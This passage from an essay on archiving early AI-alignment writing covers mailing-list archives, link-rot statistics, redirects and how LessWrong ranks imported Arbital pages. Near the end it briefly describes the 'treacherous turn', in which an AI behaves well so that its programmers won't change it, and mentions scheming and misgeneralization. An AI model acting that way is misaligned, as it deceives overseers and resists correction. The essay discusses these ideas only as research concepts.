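Dai's more ambitious idea was to import SL4 into Google Groups, which seemed likely to stay online for the foreseeable future. Readers could already search many of Dai's other posts there by author, and would be able to search SL4 the same way. Dai offered to do the work if someone supplied the complete archive as a mailbox file, and to do the same for the Extropians list. Dai's own SL4 collection went back only to 2002, so it lacked the first two years.

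Readers liked the plan, but some time later Dai reported that nobody had sent either archive. A reader objected that a copy of SL4 had been on Dropbox for eight days. Its file name has the date 15 May 2011. Dai found that it was a scrape of the website, which was no use for this purpose.

### Why the web pages were not enough

Dai needed an mbox file with every e-mail's original headers. Hibbard kept some SL4 messages in this form, which preserves header information that a web archive leaves out.

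One is from June 2006, when Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about two of Yudkowsky's draft papers on AI risk. Hibbard had proposed making AI safe by training it with rewards. Yudkowsky said he had found a general problem with this kind of training, so Hibbard could not answer it by appealing to an unspecified better algorithm. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had given only particular examples and had not shown a general problem.

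The raw messages start with the sender's address and a date, followed by headers for the time, the recipients and the reply address. According to these headers, both men sent their messages to SL4 and copied three other lists: the World Transhumanist Association's discussion list, the continuing Extropians list and one on artificial general intelligence. Any replies from readers of those lists may therefore be in other archives.

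SL4's web archive was made with Hypermail, a program that turns a mailbox into linked web pages. The page for Yudkowsky's 2002 reply to Goertzel shows his name, his e-mail address, the date and the text, but not the recipients. To import the archive into Google Groups, Dai would have had to convert thousands of these pages back into e-mails, and wanted to avoid that if possible. The simplest solution was to get the original mailbox from Yudkowsky, but he had not answered when Dai asked for it a few years earlier.

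The import into Google Groups apparently never happened. Ten years later Ngo still had to offer money for a readable copy. One volunteer downloaded the messages from sl4.org and joined the web pages end to end, producing the 128-mebibyte file that crashed a browser. The volunteer admitted that this was "an ugly hack", since the result is not a valid web page. The other respondent recommended hypetombox.pl, a program that turns Hypermail's pages back into an mbox, which is the job Dai had hoped to avoid in 2011. Nothing in the discussion shows that anyone used the program.

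An mbox preserves messages but not their web addresses. SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, warned its members of this in 2026, when the company hosting its mailing list was about to end the service. The group planned to move its complete archive to a new provider, but the new software uses different addresses, so every link to an old message would lead to a "not found" page, including any in the members' published work.

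SL4 had already been through a change of this kind. Yudkowsky's 2002 links to the AI-box messages go to an archive on sysopmind.com, not sl4.org. Message numbers there seem to have restarted each month, since the three messages from July are numbered between 66 and 98, and the four from March have similar numbers. The five-digit number from 2007 seems to come from a different numbering system. If so, a reader can't update an old link just by changing the domain name, and has to look up the message by date and subject.

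### The copies that readers use now

sl4.org was still supplying messages in August 2021, when Ngo's volunteer downloaded them. It is unclear whether it does so today, and Gwern's forecast has about three more years to run. Either way, readers have Dai's copy.

It is also unclear exactly when Dai put that copy online. According to a note at the bottom of the 2002 "supergoal stability" message, Hypermail generated the archive on 17 July 2013, so Dai must have copied this version on or after that day. The time in the note is in the Mountain time zone, as in copies of the Extropians archive from 2002. This suggests that Hypermail was running on the list's own server and Dai took the finished pages from there. The Extropians copy is probably also later than the 2011 discussion, since Dai was asking other people for that archive then.

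The text in Dai's copy differs slightly from what subscribers received. Yudkowsky's message of May 2002 ends with a link to intelligence.org, but his institute did not use that address until it became MIRI in 2013. The line below the link still has the institute's old name. His AI-box message from July 2002, in a copy of the Extropians archive made that November, has the institute's old address, singinst.org. Somebody evidently replaced the old address in the SL4 archive, perhaps in every message at once. The change helps anyone who clicks on the link and doesn't affect the argument, but a reader who took the page for an exact record could date the institute's present address eleven years too early.

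Nobody seems to have published a count of the original messages, so it is hard to say how complete the copy is. A researcher could compare its index with the 2011 scrape or the Wayback Machine's pages, though these would share any gaps already in the web archive.

The copy does include some of the website around the messages. The page about the chat room, *SL4 Chat*, still has all of its advice, including a warning to newcomers that a person who answers their questions may have wandered in from another room and think "the Singularity is a kind of fish". Times are given in Atlanta time, which the page calls "Singularity Standard Time". The schedule still lists a discussion of the Accelerating Change 2004 conference for "Wed, 10 2004", with no month. The tenth fell on a Wednesday in both March and November that year, and November is more likely because the conference took place then.

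Neither the chat server the page describes nor the Java applet for reaching it works now. The server ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's, so visitors to one could also see the other's rooms, and several overlapping groups depended on a single computer. The page still explains how to connect, down to the port number, and refers readers to a wiki for more about the scheduled chats. It has no link to a record of what people said in them.

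### The break in the Extropians archive

The older Extropians messages are valuable partly because they show people holding views they later gave up. In September 1998, Hanson led a two-week discussion of the singularity, the idea that creating superhuman intelligence would change the world beyond our understanding. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who had popularized the idea, replied through Hanson. Hanson wanted to test one definite claim about how fast progress would become, but stopped trying when he learned that Vinge had many different scenarios in mind. Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the singularity to come from AI, because improving human brains would take years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy.

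Eleven months later, Yudkowsky argued on the same list that some goals are simply "true", and that any rational system would arrive at them just as it would arrive at the speed of light. Over a decade after that, he defended nearly the opposite view in Arbital's article on the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Someone who has only the Arbital article can't see that he once argued the other side.

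Several copies of the extropians list's messages exist. Dai hosts an index, which *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes as difficult to navigate, and the raw data can be downloaded separately. Another copy is on diyhpl.us, where the pages are dated 1 and 2 November 2002 at the bottom. The interactive site combines the list's messages with those of its successor, extropy-chat.

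The archive of extropy-chat begins about a year and a half after Dai's copy of the old list ends. Adrian Tymes, who belonged to both lists, insisted that they were the same list in practically every sense. As evidence, he suggested checking whether the most frequent authors in the old archive also appear in the new one.

People probably kept writing to the Extropians list during the months missing from its archive. The gap seems to fall in 2002 and 2003, and the timeline of Dai's writing includes three threads that Dai started on the list in 2003: one in February about weapons inspections in Iraq, one in May about a market approach to terrorism, and one in August called "a simulated utilitarian". If these dates fall within the gap, the list was still active and only the archive is missing. Subscribers may have the messages in their own mailboxes, which is how the list's earliest years survived.

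The institute behind the list has not looked after its own record well. Deku-shrub, a volunteer who works on the history of transhumanism, described the institute's website as defunct, very slow and broken. Deku-shrub has pieced together most issues of the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, from 1988 to 1996. Few of the list's own messages from that period are public.

### A public list that led to a private one

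Dai announced everything-list on the Extropians list on 15 January 1998. Its subject was the idea that all possible universes exist, and what this would mean for probability and choice. A person with copies in many universes can't simply ask what will happen next, and has to decide how much weight to give each copy. In January 1999, Dai proposed on everything-list that an experience counts for more if a shorter computer program can pick it out, an idea people later called UDASSA. In August 2002, Dai posted "a framework for multiverse decision theory".

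These threads were early steps toward updateless decision theory, which Dai introduced on LessWrong in 2009. In that theory, an agent chooses the best policy for responding to whatever it might observe, instead of updating on what it has seen and then choosing an action. Dai reported in *everything-list and the Singularity* (2010) that many people at Yudkowsky's institute had followed the list for years, and that they received its central idea very well when Dai visited for a small workshop on decision theory.

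By then Dai was moving to LessWrong. Readers there could vote on posts and comments and held one another to fairly strict standards of clarity, and the layout made it easier to see who was answering whom. Dai invited the list's other members to come too, and warned them to read up on rationality before getting into arguments.

Everything-list is among the easiest of these early lists to read today. Google Groups displays its messages and replies, and a separate service, the Mail Archive, has a copy. Dai had wanted to host SL4 the same way. Everything-list was still active in 2014, when a member called Brent forwarded a MIRI newsletter and wondered whether another member's theory might prove that nobody can ensure an AI's friendliness.

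Yudkowsky had also tried running a closed list, which he started in spring 1999 for people actively working to bring about the singularity. Its charter, *LIST* (1999), ruled out futuristic debate and limited membership so that people could discuss "semi-private issues". The charter gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", but that day was a Thursday. The list almost certainly launched on Sunday 11 April, because *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999), written two days before that, still describes the launch as upcoming.

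In the same message, he said he was thinking of posting a weekly summary to the Extropians list, without names or proprietary ideas, for people who wanted to know what they would be missing. Later readers could have learned from these summaries roughly what the group was working on, but not who had thought of it. It is unclear whether he ever wrote any.

The closed list that alignment researchers refer to most is decision-theory-workshop, which, judging by its name, probably grew out of the meeting Dai attended. In 2011, readers discussing SL4's future listed it among the places where Dai's ideas were scattered, along with one-logic, a list outsiders know little about beyond its name. Many early users of MIRI's Agent Foundations Forum came from a closed group, which was probably the workshop list. If so, the forum was partly meant to move such conversations somewhere other people could read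 them.

At least one result from decision-theory-workshop had already become public. In 2010 a LessWrong user called cousin_it published "What a reduction of 'could' could look like", and explained at the top that it expanded a comment, which was a repost of an e-mail to the list. The post is about what it means to say that an agent could have done something else, when the agent is a computer program and will do only one thing.

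In cousin_it's answer, the agent has the complete code of its world, including its own code. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, the payoff will be 1,000", and takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. The agent "could" take any action that appears in those proofs, even though it will take only one. Later researchers studied how such an agent can go wrong, for instance by proving something misleading about an action it is not going to take.

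Readers of the post can see the finished idea and the public comments below it, but not whether someone on the list had suggested part of it, which versions failed, or what the first objections were. The Agent Foundations Forum later recorded that kind of work in public, but before 2015 much of it was in e-mails that only the members received.

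## How many links in older alignment writing no longer work?

Nobody seems to have published a rate of dead links for LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or MIRI's papers, but studies of other sites allow a rough estimate. If links in alignment posts have lasted as well as links in the *New York Times*, about four in ten of those made in 2008 still open a page in 2026, and about three in ten still show what the writer cited.

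### The one count from LessWrong

The closest thing to a measurement is *96 Bad Links in the Sequences*, which the LessWrong user Alexandros posted, apparently in 2011. The Sequences are essays that Yudkowsky first wrote for Overcoming Bias and then moved to LessWrong. Alexandros collected 702 of Yudkowsky's posts, about 918,000 words, and used a program to test every link in them to overcomingbias.com. It found 96 bad links, which Alexandros later corrected to 92. Some returned a 404 error, and others that had once led to a particular comment now opened only the article above it.

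Alexandros didn't say how many links the program had tested, so this count can't be converted to a rate. The program also skipped links to all other sites, though Alexandros offered to include those if somebody would make the repairs. A commenter who ran a link checker on gwern.net had never tried it on LessWrong because they expected it to find too many broken links.

Links to comments were the hardest to repair. Somebody had to find the old page in the Wayback Machine, see which comment the link had led to, and then look for the same comment on LessWrong. One reader found these broken links especially annoying when a post's argument depended on the comment. The list of bad links is on an outside notepad site, piratepad.net, so readers can see it only if the link to that site works.

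### What other studies count as dead

The most useful study for this purpose is by John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain, who described it in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2021. It covers links that writers chose to include and gives results by year. Engineers at the *New York Times* extracted 2.28 million links to other sites from 553,693 articles published between 1996 and mid-2019. The researchers tested the 72% that led to a specific page instead of a home page. Their program visited each address and counted the link as rotted if the page was gone or unreachable.

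A quarter of the links had rotted. The share was 6% for links from 2018, 43% for 2008 and 72% for 1998.

People then checked 4,500 of the links that the program had passed as intact. In 13% of cases, the page no longer had the information the article had referred to. For links from 2009, the figure was 25%. One article from 2008 linked to a New York City Council member's page, and the same address now leads to the website of whoever holds the seat.

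Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled pages instead of links. It took about 90,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and tested whether they still opened in October 2023. It counted a page as gone only if the request returned one of nine error codes that definitely mean the page or its server no longer exists, so a page whose text had completely changed still counted as accessible. Even by this strict test, 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone. Across all eleven years the figure was 25%, made up of 16% that had disappeared from sites that still worked and 9% from sites that no longer existed.

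### Half of the links every fifteen years

If the same fraction of the surviving links stops working each year, links have a half-life. With a half-life of h years, the share still working after t years is 2^(−t/h). The table compares this formula, with h = 15, to the *Times* figures. Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain don't give the date of their test, so the table uses 2020 as an assumed date.

| Year of the link | Age in 2020 | Dead if h = 15 | Dead in the study | Half-life that fits exactly |
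|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 years | 9% | 6% | 22 years |
| 2008 | 12 years | 43% | 43% | 15 years |
| 1998 | 22 years | 64% | 72% | 12 years |

The formula is right for 2008, but it predicts too many dead links among new links and too few among the oldest. This may be because the sites of 1998 were less stable than later ones or because links die faster as they age, but three figures are too few to tell which.

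Newer data support a half-life of about 15 years, which would leave 40% of links dead after eleven years and 43% after twelve. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) collected 88,000 outside links from *Times* pages published in 2013 and found 40% of them dead. Pew's 38% after ten years corresponds to a half-life of 14.5 years. But Pew also found that about a fifth of the pages from 2021 were gone after two years, about twice what a 15-year half-life gives. A random sample of the web probably includes many short-lived pages that nobody would cite.

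*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) reports a much shorter half-life. The study sampled 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine and found that 35% still led to a live page in 2023. It put the half-life at nine years for home pages and one year for pages deeper in a site, but calculated both figures only from addresses that had already died. If the half-life were one year, one *Times* link in 4,096 would still work after twelve years, but more than half did.

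Links made in 2008 are 18 years old in 2026. With a half-life of 15 years, 2^(−18/15), or 44%, of them would still work. With the 12-year half-life that fits the oldest *Times* links, 35% would. About 40% is a reasonable middle estimate.

If content drift has affected a quarter of the surviving links, the same share as among the 2009 links in the *Times*, the 44% falls to 33%. Drift has presumably continued since that test. At the same pace, it would have affected about 38% of the surviving links by now, leaving 27% of the original links still working and leading to the content originally cited.

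All this is extrapolated from newspaper links, and links in alignment writing may rot more or less often. Many links on LessWrong lead to other LessWrong posts, whose old addresses the team redirected. But alignment writers also often link to academics' pages, and Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain found that links to specific pages on university sites were more likely than average to rot.

The share of dead links also depends on who chose the links. In *URI decay*, Bray (2015) tested 12,373 links on his own blog and found that just over 5% of the five-year-old ones were dead. *Archiving URLs* cites 25% for links of the same age that users had saved on Pinboard, a bookmarking site, while the formula gives 21% for that age.

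Gwern estimated in *Archiving URLs* that if 3% of links die each year, a link made in 2011 has about a 16% chance of lasting until 2070. Gwern thought an annual loss of 50% more realistic, which would leave none. The *Times* figures imply a much slower loss. With a 15-year half-life, about 4.5% of links die each year, and about 7% of those made in 2011 would last until 2070.

Gwern calculated that, at the 3% rate, between 336 and 394 of the site's 2,200 non-Wikipedia links would still work. That range is too narrow because it assumes that links fail independently. When a domain closes, all the links to it stop working at once.

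The text behind a dead link may still be available elsewhere. The closest parallel to MIRI's papers is a 2000 study by Lawrence and colleagues, which *Evaluating Methods to Rediscover Missing Web Pages from the Web Infrastructure* (2009) summarizes. Between 23% and 53% of the web addresses in computer science papers from 1994 to 1999 no longer worked, but after a partly manual search, only 3% of the pages were still missing. The pages in that study had disappeared quite recently, so a search for pages cited twenty years ago would probably find a smaller share.

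### Why the links died

MIRI's old address, singinst.org, came from its original name, which *Timeline of the rationality community* gives as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Since the move to intelligence.org, every older link to its site has depended on the institute keeping its former domain. In a comment on Alexandros's post, for example, a member of the institute's staff asks for further corrections by e-mail at a singinst.org address. A reader can repair an old link by typing the new domain if nothing else in the address changed, but has to search by title if the institute also rearranged its pages.

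Links can also break when a site keeps its name but changes how it builds addresses. The bad links that Alexandros found broke this way when Overcoming Bias was reorganized after the essays had moved to LessWrong. No articles were lost, but the part of the address that identified a comment no longer worked.

Conversion can break a link even if the address is still correct. In the Alignment Forum's copy of *History of Less Wrong*, a sentence about recruiting users from SL4 contains the full web address of an article about SL4 on another wiki. The import program evidently did not recognize the old wiki's link syntax and left the address as ordinary text. A link checker would not report this because the address is no longer a link.

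Some links break because authors delete their own work, and redirects cannot fix these. One commenter suggested that a few of Alexandros's comment links had failed because Roko, once among LessWrong's top contributors, had deleted all his posts and comments.

Personal websites often disappear when their owners stop maintaining them. *Archiving URLs* gives the example of Robert Bradbury's 1999 paper on Matrioshka brains, hypothetical computers built around a star. The page had disappeared and Gwern knew of no other copy online, so gwern.net now hosts one from an earlier download.

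### The links in one old thread

The LessWrong thread of 2011 about closing SL4 shows several of these causes on a small scale. Four of its links are written out in full:

| Link | What it led to | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| weidai.com | Dai's home page | The domain still works |
| gwern.net | Gwern's home page | Works, but the site has grown a great deal |
| A file on dl.dropbox.com | A scrape of the SL4 website | Dead, since the service has closed |
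| A page on replay.waybackmachine.org | SL4's message index in March 2009 | Out of date, but a reader can rebuild it |

Two of the four links still work without repair after fifteen years. This matches a 15-year half-life, but four links are far too few to confirm it, and the two that work are home pages, which last longer than other pages.

The Dropbox link was part of an attempt to save SL4, but it stopped working before many of the pages it was meant to preserve. Dropbox ended the public folders that such links relied on in 2017. The file's name includes the date and "sl4.org", so a reader can tell what is missing and ask whether anyone kept a copy.

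The Wayback Machine link is easier to repair, although the Internet Archive now uses a different address for its copies. The old link contains the original page's address and the time of the copy, down to the second, so a reader can put both into the current format and request the same copy.

The thread's other links are attached to ordinary words. Gwern linked to at least one of the e-mails that proposed the closure, presumably in SL4's own archive. Dai's copy of that archive dates from 2013 or later, so it should include the e-mail. A link to a LessWrong comment depends on LessWrong's redirects. Dai also linked to two Google Groups pages for searching Dai's old posts. Saved copies of those pages would be of little use because the search ran on Google's server.

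Link-shortening services cause worse problems than Dropbox did, because a short address is a few random characters with no title, date or original domain. An *Economist* article quoted on the blog page *Link rot* (2008) explains that if the company behind the short links disappears, readers have little hope of finding out where they led. Even a large company can stop supporting its links. Google announced that its goo.gl links would stop working in August 2025, although it later made an exception for links still in use.

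### Redirects

A redirect repairs every link to a page at once, including those in posts that nobody will edit again, but only as long as somebody maintains it. Alexandros found that some links in the Sequences went to overcomingbias.com, which redirected readers back to LessWrong. By then Overcoming Bias was Hanson's personal blog, so a link from one LessWrong essay to another depended on Hanson's server. Any redirects from arbital.com will likewise depend on that domain.

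Promises to maintain redirects are hard to rely on. In *Broken links to the previous mailing list archive*, a thread on the Bitcoin Development Mailing List, programmers discuss old archive links that had stopped working. According to an earlier message, the Linux Foundation, the list's former host, had "either offered or agreed to maintain archive permalinks". One member suggested that the list buy its own domain, since no foundation could be expected to last as long as Bitcoin.

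Of about 11 million addresses that redirected visitors in Garg and colleagues' sample, roughly half led to a live page and half to an error. Some of the live pages were no more useful than an error, such as online pharmacies and login screens. In the sample, 489 addresses on 82 domains redirected to a copy of the Rick Astley music video used for "rickrolling", a prank in which people click on a link and unexpectedly get the song.

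Gwern also objects that redirects give one page several addresses. The Wayback Machine may have a copy under only one of them, and a reader who knows only another will conclude that no copy exists. Gwern therefore replaces redirected links on gwern.net with the final address. That works for one person's site but would be a large job on LessWrong, where thousands of people have written posts.

### Saving the page when citing it

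The surest way to preserve a linked page as the writer saw it is to save a copy at the time, because the text may have changed before a later copy is made. Perma.cc's *So how bad a problem is link-rot?* (2019) cites a study of 3.5 million scholarly articles in which 75% of the links had no archived copy from within two weeks of the article's publication.

Perma.cc is a service of the Harvard Law School Library. An author gives it a web address, and it saves the page and supplies a short link to the copy. By 2019 it had saved nearly a million citations. Like all short links, its links don't show what the original page was. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article avoids this problem by printing each original address beside its Perma.cc link, so a reader can try one if the other fails.

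The Internet Archive offers an add-on for WordPress blogs that finds the links in each post, saves any linked page that the Wayback Machine doesn't have, and sends readers to the archived copy if the original stops working. The add-on redirects readers only when it detects a broken link, so it is less useful against content drift.

Gavin Leech's program *rotgone* replaces the links on a site with links to archived copies, whether or not the originals still work. This prevents drift, but it also sends readers to an old copy when the live page might be better. A LessWrong post, for example, may have gained corrections and ten years of comments. A setting restores the original links.

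*The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) argues that saving pages should be a normal part of running a website, not an emergency measure. Its example is a school in Tehran that moved to a new domain and lost the visible contents of its old site within about two years after the writer left.

Gwern once used a program to test every link on gwern.net each month and looked for a replacement for each dead one. In February 2020 Gwern began saving linked pages in advance instead. About 60 days after a link first appears on the site, software opens the page in a browser, lets its scripts run, and saves the result as a single file. Gwern checks every copy by hand, because many are faulty or cluttered with advertisements. Readers who click on the link then get the copy. By March 2023 the collection covered 14,352 links and took up 47 gigabytes.

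*Archiving URLs* argues that saving every page reduces total work if repairing a dead link takes more than two or three times as long as saving a page. The half-life calculation gives a similar threshold. With a half-life of 15 years, 37% of links die within ten years, so saving every page means saving about 2.7 pages (1 ÷ 0.37) for each repair avoided. Over 18 years, the figure falls to 1.8.

The copies on gwern.net are mainly for that site's readers. Gwern hides them from search engines, partly because the owners of the original pages might object, and doesn't promise to keep them forever. The copies also don't include pages that disappeared before anyone saved them.

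### What the Wayback Machine misses

A program can find the Wayback Machine's copy of a page closest to a given date and replace a dead link with that copy's address. *Archiving URLs* recommends requesting a date before the page existed, such as 1 January 1990, to get the oldest copy, because later copies are more likely to show an error message or a spammer's advertisements. This works well for an essay that never changed, but for a wiki page cited in 2012, the copy closest to 2012 is better, because the oldest one may be an early draft.

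The share of dead pages with an archived copy varies widely between samples. The Internet Archive had copies of about four in ten of the dead 2013 pages in Pew's general sample. Since 38% of that year's pages had died, about 23% were neither online nor in the Wayback Machine. In the Internet Archive's own sample of *Times* links, only about 2% had vanished completely. But it took those links from *Times* pages it had already saved, and it acknowledges that it was more likely to have saved the linked pages too. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) reports copies of 680 of 824 dead online research repositories, or 83%, though a copy of a repository's front page may not include the papers in it.

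Alignment posts probably fall somewhere in between. People link to well-known essays from many places, which helps the Wayback Machine find them, but it may never have crawled a researcher's little-known notes. Even archived pages may have few copies. Garg and colleagues found a median of seven per address, and the Wayback Machine had not crawled 83% of their addresses in 2021. Seven copies may be plenty for a finished essay, but they can miss most versions of a wiki article edited over ten years.

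The Internet Archive also has trouble with pages that depend heavily on JavaScript, the language of most programs that run inside a web page. When a program that doesn't run JavaScript opens the Alignment Forum's page for *96 Bad Links in the Sequences*, it gets the title, a login button and a notice that the site needs JavaScript, but none of the post's text. The server reports no error, so an archive could record this as a successful copy.

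Some sites now block the Wayback Machine's crawlers, the programs that collect its copies. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports a count of 23 major news sites that block one of these crawlers, and Reddit blocks it too. The *Guardian* lets the crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages. Local papers have also started blocking the archive, and *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes a reporter who relies on archived articles from papers that have closed.

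The *New York Times*, the source of the best figures on link rot, is among the publishers blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers. A Times spokesperson quoted in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* said that the Wayback Machine gave AI companies and others unauthorized access to the paper's articles. The Internet Archive replies that it built the Wayback Machine for human readers and limits bulk downloading.

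Blocking a crawler prevents new copies but doesn't by itself remove old ones. A *Times* article linked in 2008 may therefore still have an archived copy, while one linked in 2026 may not unless the person who cited it saved the page.

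## Why is preserved writing still hard to find?

A reader without a link to an old text has to search for it, often not knowing which site the author used or what people called the idea at the time. LessWrong ranks and recommends the pages it imported, and a volunteer has built a new interface for the Extropians list. Language models could help when terms have changed, but there is little evidence yet of how well they find this material.

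### One author, many archives

*Timeline of Wei Dai publications* is a hand-made index of Dai's writing by date, venue and title. Its five main venues are the Extropians list, everything-list, SL4, LessWrong and Cypherpunks, a list about cryptography and privacy. Even this careful index can mislead, because its opening summary ends Dai's Cypherpunks period in 1996 but its Cypherpunks entries continue until November 1998. That month, Dai posted to the list about b-money, a design for digital money that the bitcoin paper later cited.

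The timeline mostly lists threads that Dai started, and its compiler warns that it probably misses substantive replies. Those missing replies could be important. One reply that the timeline does include, from January 1999, seems to contain the first version of UDASSA. Its title is "Re: consciousness based on information or computation?", and a search for "UDASSA" would not find it because nobody had coined the name yet.

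Titles don't help much on SL4 either. Dai started 14 threads there, including "prove your source code", "trade or merge?" and "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers", all in 2008. A year later, Dai published "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation" on LessWrong. Judging by the titles, all four are about how AIs could trust or join with one another, but only the LessWrong title contains the word "cooperation".

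About 40 of the timeline's entries are from everything-list. In January 2026, the *Everything List* page on Google Groups showed 5,812 conversations, and members were still posting. The timeline has nothing from the two closed lists where Dai also wrote, one-logic and decision-theory-workshop.

### Old names for current ideas

Arbital's *Context disaster* is about AIs that behave well only until they become smarter, a problem researchers now mostly call "misgeneralization". The article doesn't use that word, so an exact search for it will miss the article, though it can find LessWrong's reading list, which mentions both terms. The copy on the Alignment Forum still has the article's footnote with a request for a better name.

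The newer word also covers only part of the article. One section uses V for how good an outcome is by human values, with zero for never running the AI, and U for what the AI is pursuing. Under "more options, more problems", the AI always picks the available policy with the highest expected U. That policy has an expected V above zero while the AI has few options, but below zero when it has more. An AI built to produce smiles might start by doing good work for people and end by filling galaxies with tiny smiling faces. This is close to what researchers now call misgeneralization.

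In a "treacherous turn", the AI knows from the start that its plan will end with V below zero, while its programmers expect the opposite. It behaves well so that they won't change it. Researchers now usually call this scheming. A reader interested in scheming therefore also needs this article, but the reading list's explanation doesn't indicate that.

A term can also stay in use while its meaning changes. The obormot.net mirror's index of Arbital pages includes "Paul Christiano's AI control blog" and a post called "Modeling AI control with humans". Christiano used "AI control" to mean roughly what people now call alignment. The phrase now usually means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it is not aligned, so a search for it returns pages on both subjects.

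### Different copies of the same page

"Context disaster" is on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, and GreaterWrong's separate copies of LessWrong and Arbital. The obormot.net mirror and Borhanian's files should have it too. Search engines usually show one of several near-identical pages and hide the others, so a reader may not realize that other copies exist.

GreaterWrong's copy of Arbital includes some passages that the Alignment Forum's copy lacks. They are labelled "comment:" and appear to be notes and an earlier draft that Arbital's software hid from visitors. In one of them, an AI produces smiles by stretching people's mouths with steel fingers. A reader who remembers this passage from GreaterWrong will not find it on the Alignment Forum, and anyone who quotes it may be quoting a draft that the author had discarded.

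### Why posts get more readers than wiki pages

A new LessWrong post appears on the front page with a date, and readers vote on it and discuss it while it is new. Imported wiki pages are not introduced to readers this way. Before the import, Habryka worried in *Proposal* that listing personal wiki pages on their authors' profiles would not bring them enough attention.

The LessWrong team dealt with the same problem when it published its reading list. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* is a wiki page, but the team also published a fixed copy as a post "to ensure visibility". The post received 208 points, and the site's editors "curated" it, choosing it for wider promotion, including by e-mail. Most of the discussion of the list is below the post. However, the post doesn't change when somebody improves the list on the wiki.

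Gwern proposed that each wiki page list the comments and posts that linked to it, so that a person who linked to a page while discussing an idea could later use the page to find those scattered comments again. Gwern expected people to use these lists more than labels, especially since LessWrong had no way to label a comment. But they help only with pages that people already know well enough to link to. Imported Arbital pages start at a disadvantage, because older posts link to arbital.com and LessWrong's software probably does not count those links.

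Readers often reach a LessWrong wiki page by clicking a label on a post, but they can't reach the pages LessWrong imported from its old wiki as wiki-only, or most Arbital articles, this way.

### How LessWrong ranks its wiki pages

LessWrong's directory of wiki pages, Concepts, lists the pages with the most likes first. A like counts for as much as the user's strong vote, which grows with the user's karma. Each page gets the score of its most popular tab. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* gives the example of a page with 30 points for its main text and 50 for a lens, which comes before a page with 40 points. In *More about Arbital*, by alexei and Yudkowsky, the main text has 4 points and the tab about Wikipedia has 12, so the page should rank as if it had 12 points.

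Soon after the import, a team member explained that much of the score came from two people, Ben Pace and the team member, who had gone through the pages and liked some of them. Without those likes, nearly all the pages would have been tied at zero. But visitors see the top pages first and can only like pages they have seen, so the two members' choices may have affected the ranking for much longer than they intended.

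The team member was answering a reader who had complained that widely used labels were hard to find. "Rationality Quotes", for example, was attached to 136 posts but had no likes, so it took many clicks to reach. The reader suggested ranking pages by (k + 10) × (t + 10), where k is the score from likes and t is the number of posts with the label. "Rationality Quotes" would then score 10 × 146, or 1,460. An Arbital article that can't be a label has t = 0, so it would need a k of 136 to match that. The formula would have helped readers who browse by label, but it would have pushed most of the Arbital articles far down the page.

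The team member preferred to rely on people's judgment and said that anyone who thinks a page deserves more attention can like it. Relying on likes is reasonable for a well-known page such as "Rationality Quotes", but it does little for an article nobody has come across. The reader had also found many pages without a category, and only administrators could assign one.

### The list of "lost" articles

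The reading list has 38 rows in two tiers of 19. The team chose the roughly twenty articles it found most engaging and valuable, then ordered them using its own taste and the opinions of paid test readers. The best articles come first unless they depend on something further down. The second tier contains articles the team considered equally good but harder or of narrower interest. "Advanced agent properties" is in both tiers, apparently by mistake.

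According to a footnote, neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed the selection or the order. The footnote is easy to miss, and because Yudkowsky's name is in the title, a reader could mistake the list for his own choice of his best work.

The list covers only a small part of what he and others wrote. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of alignment writing that includes 223 Arbital pages, so at most about one in six of those can be on the list. The list's introduction names Christiano as one of Arbital's authors, but the list includes none of his three posts in the mirror's index. The introduction also praises the guide to logarithms, which isn't on the list either.

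Other omissions probably come from how the team chose articles. Test readers are likely to prefer articles that are self-contained and enjoyable to read. The list leaves out "Diamond maximizer" and "Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI", though the latter is a collection of research problems and would be more useful than most of the first tier to someone looking for a problem to work on.

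The articles left off the list can still be reached through links in the ones it recommends, and the Concepts page has a setting that highlights everything from Arbital. Without a list, many readers would probably have opened none of the articles. The editor who curated the post had not known the idea of "epistemic and instrumental efficiency" (being smart enough that people can't predict one's mistakes) and found it useful for thinking about increasingly powerful AI.

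The recommended articles get most of the new visitors, who can then like them and move them up the Concepts page. Newcomers may also assume that the team read everything else and thought it was worse. The obormot.net index of likes is a useful check on the recommendations because it shows what Arbital's own users liked before the list existed, including "Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI". The same mirror's index of Arbital pages by editor is better for finding everything by one person.

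### A new interface for an old mailing list

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* was built with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It originally held 130,000 messages by about 2,000 people, and now holds 256,000 covering about 20 years.

Its most unusual feature is a map of the messages. A program turned each message into an embedding, a long series of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A second program, UMAP, reduced these to positions on a flat map, where messages about similar subjects appear close together even if they are worded differently. Pointing at a message highlights the rest of its thread. The maker also sorted the messages by meaning into labelled groups that readers can search for, and later added a three-dimensional map.

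The site also has more ordinary tools:

- Readers can see a whole thread in one place, with the quotations from earlier messages tidied up.
- Each author has a page of messages, in some cases with a link to a Wikipedia article or personal website.
- A glossary explains old abbreviations, such as GMI for "guaranteed minimal income", when a reader points at them.
- Every web address in a message has a small box symbol beside it that looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine.

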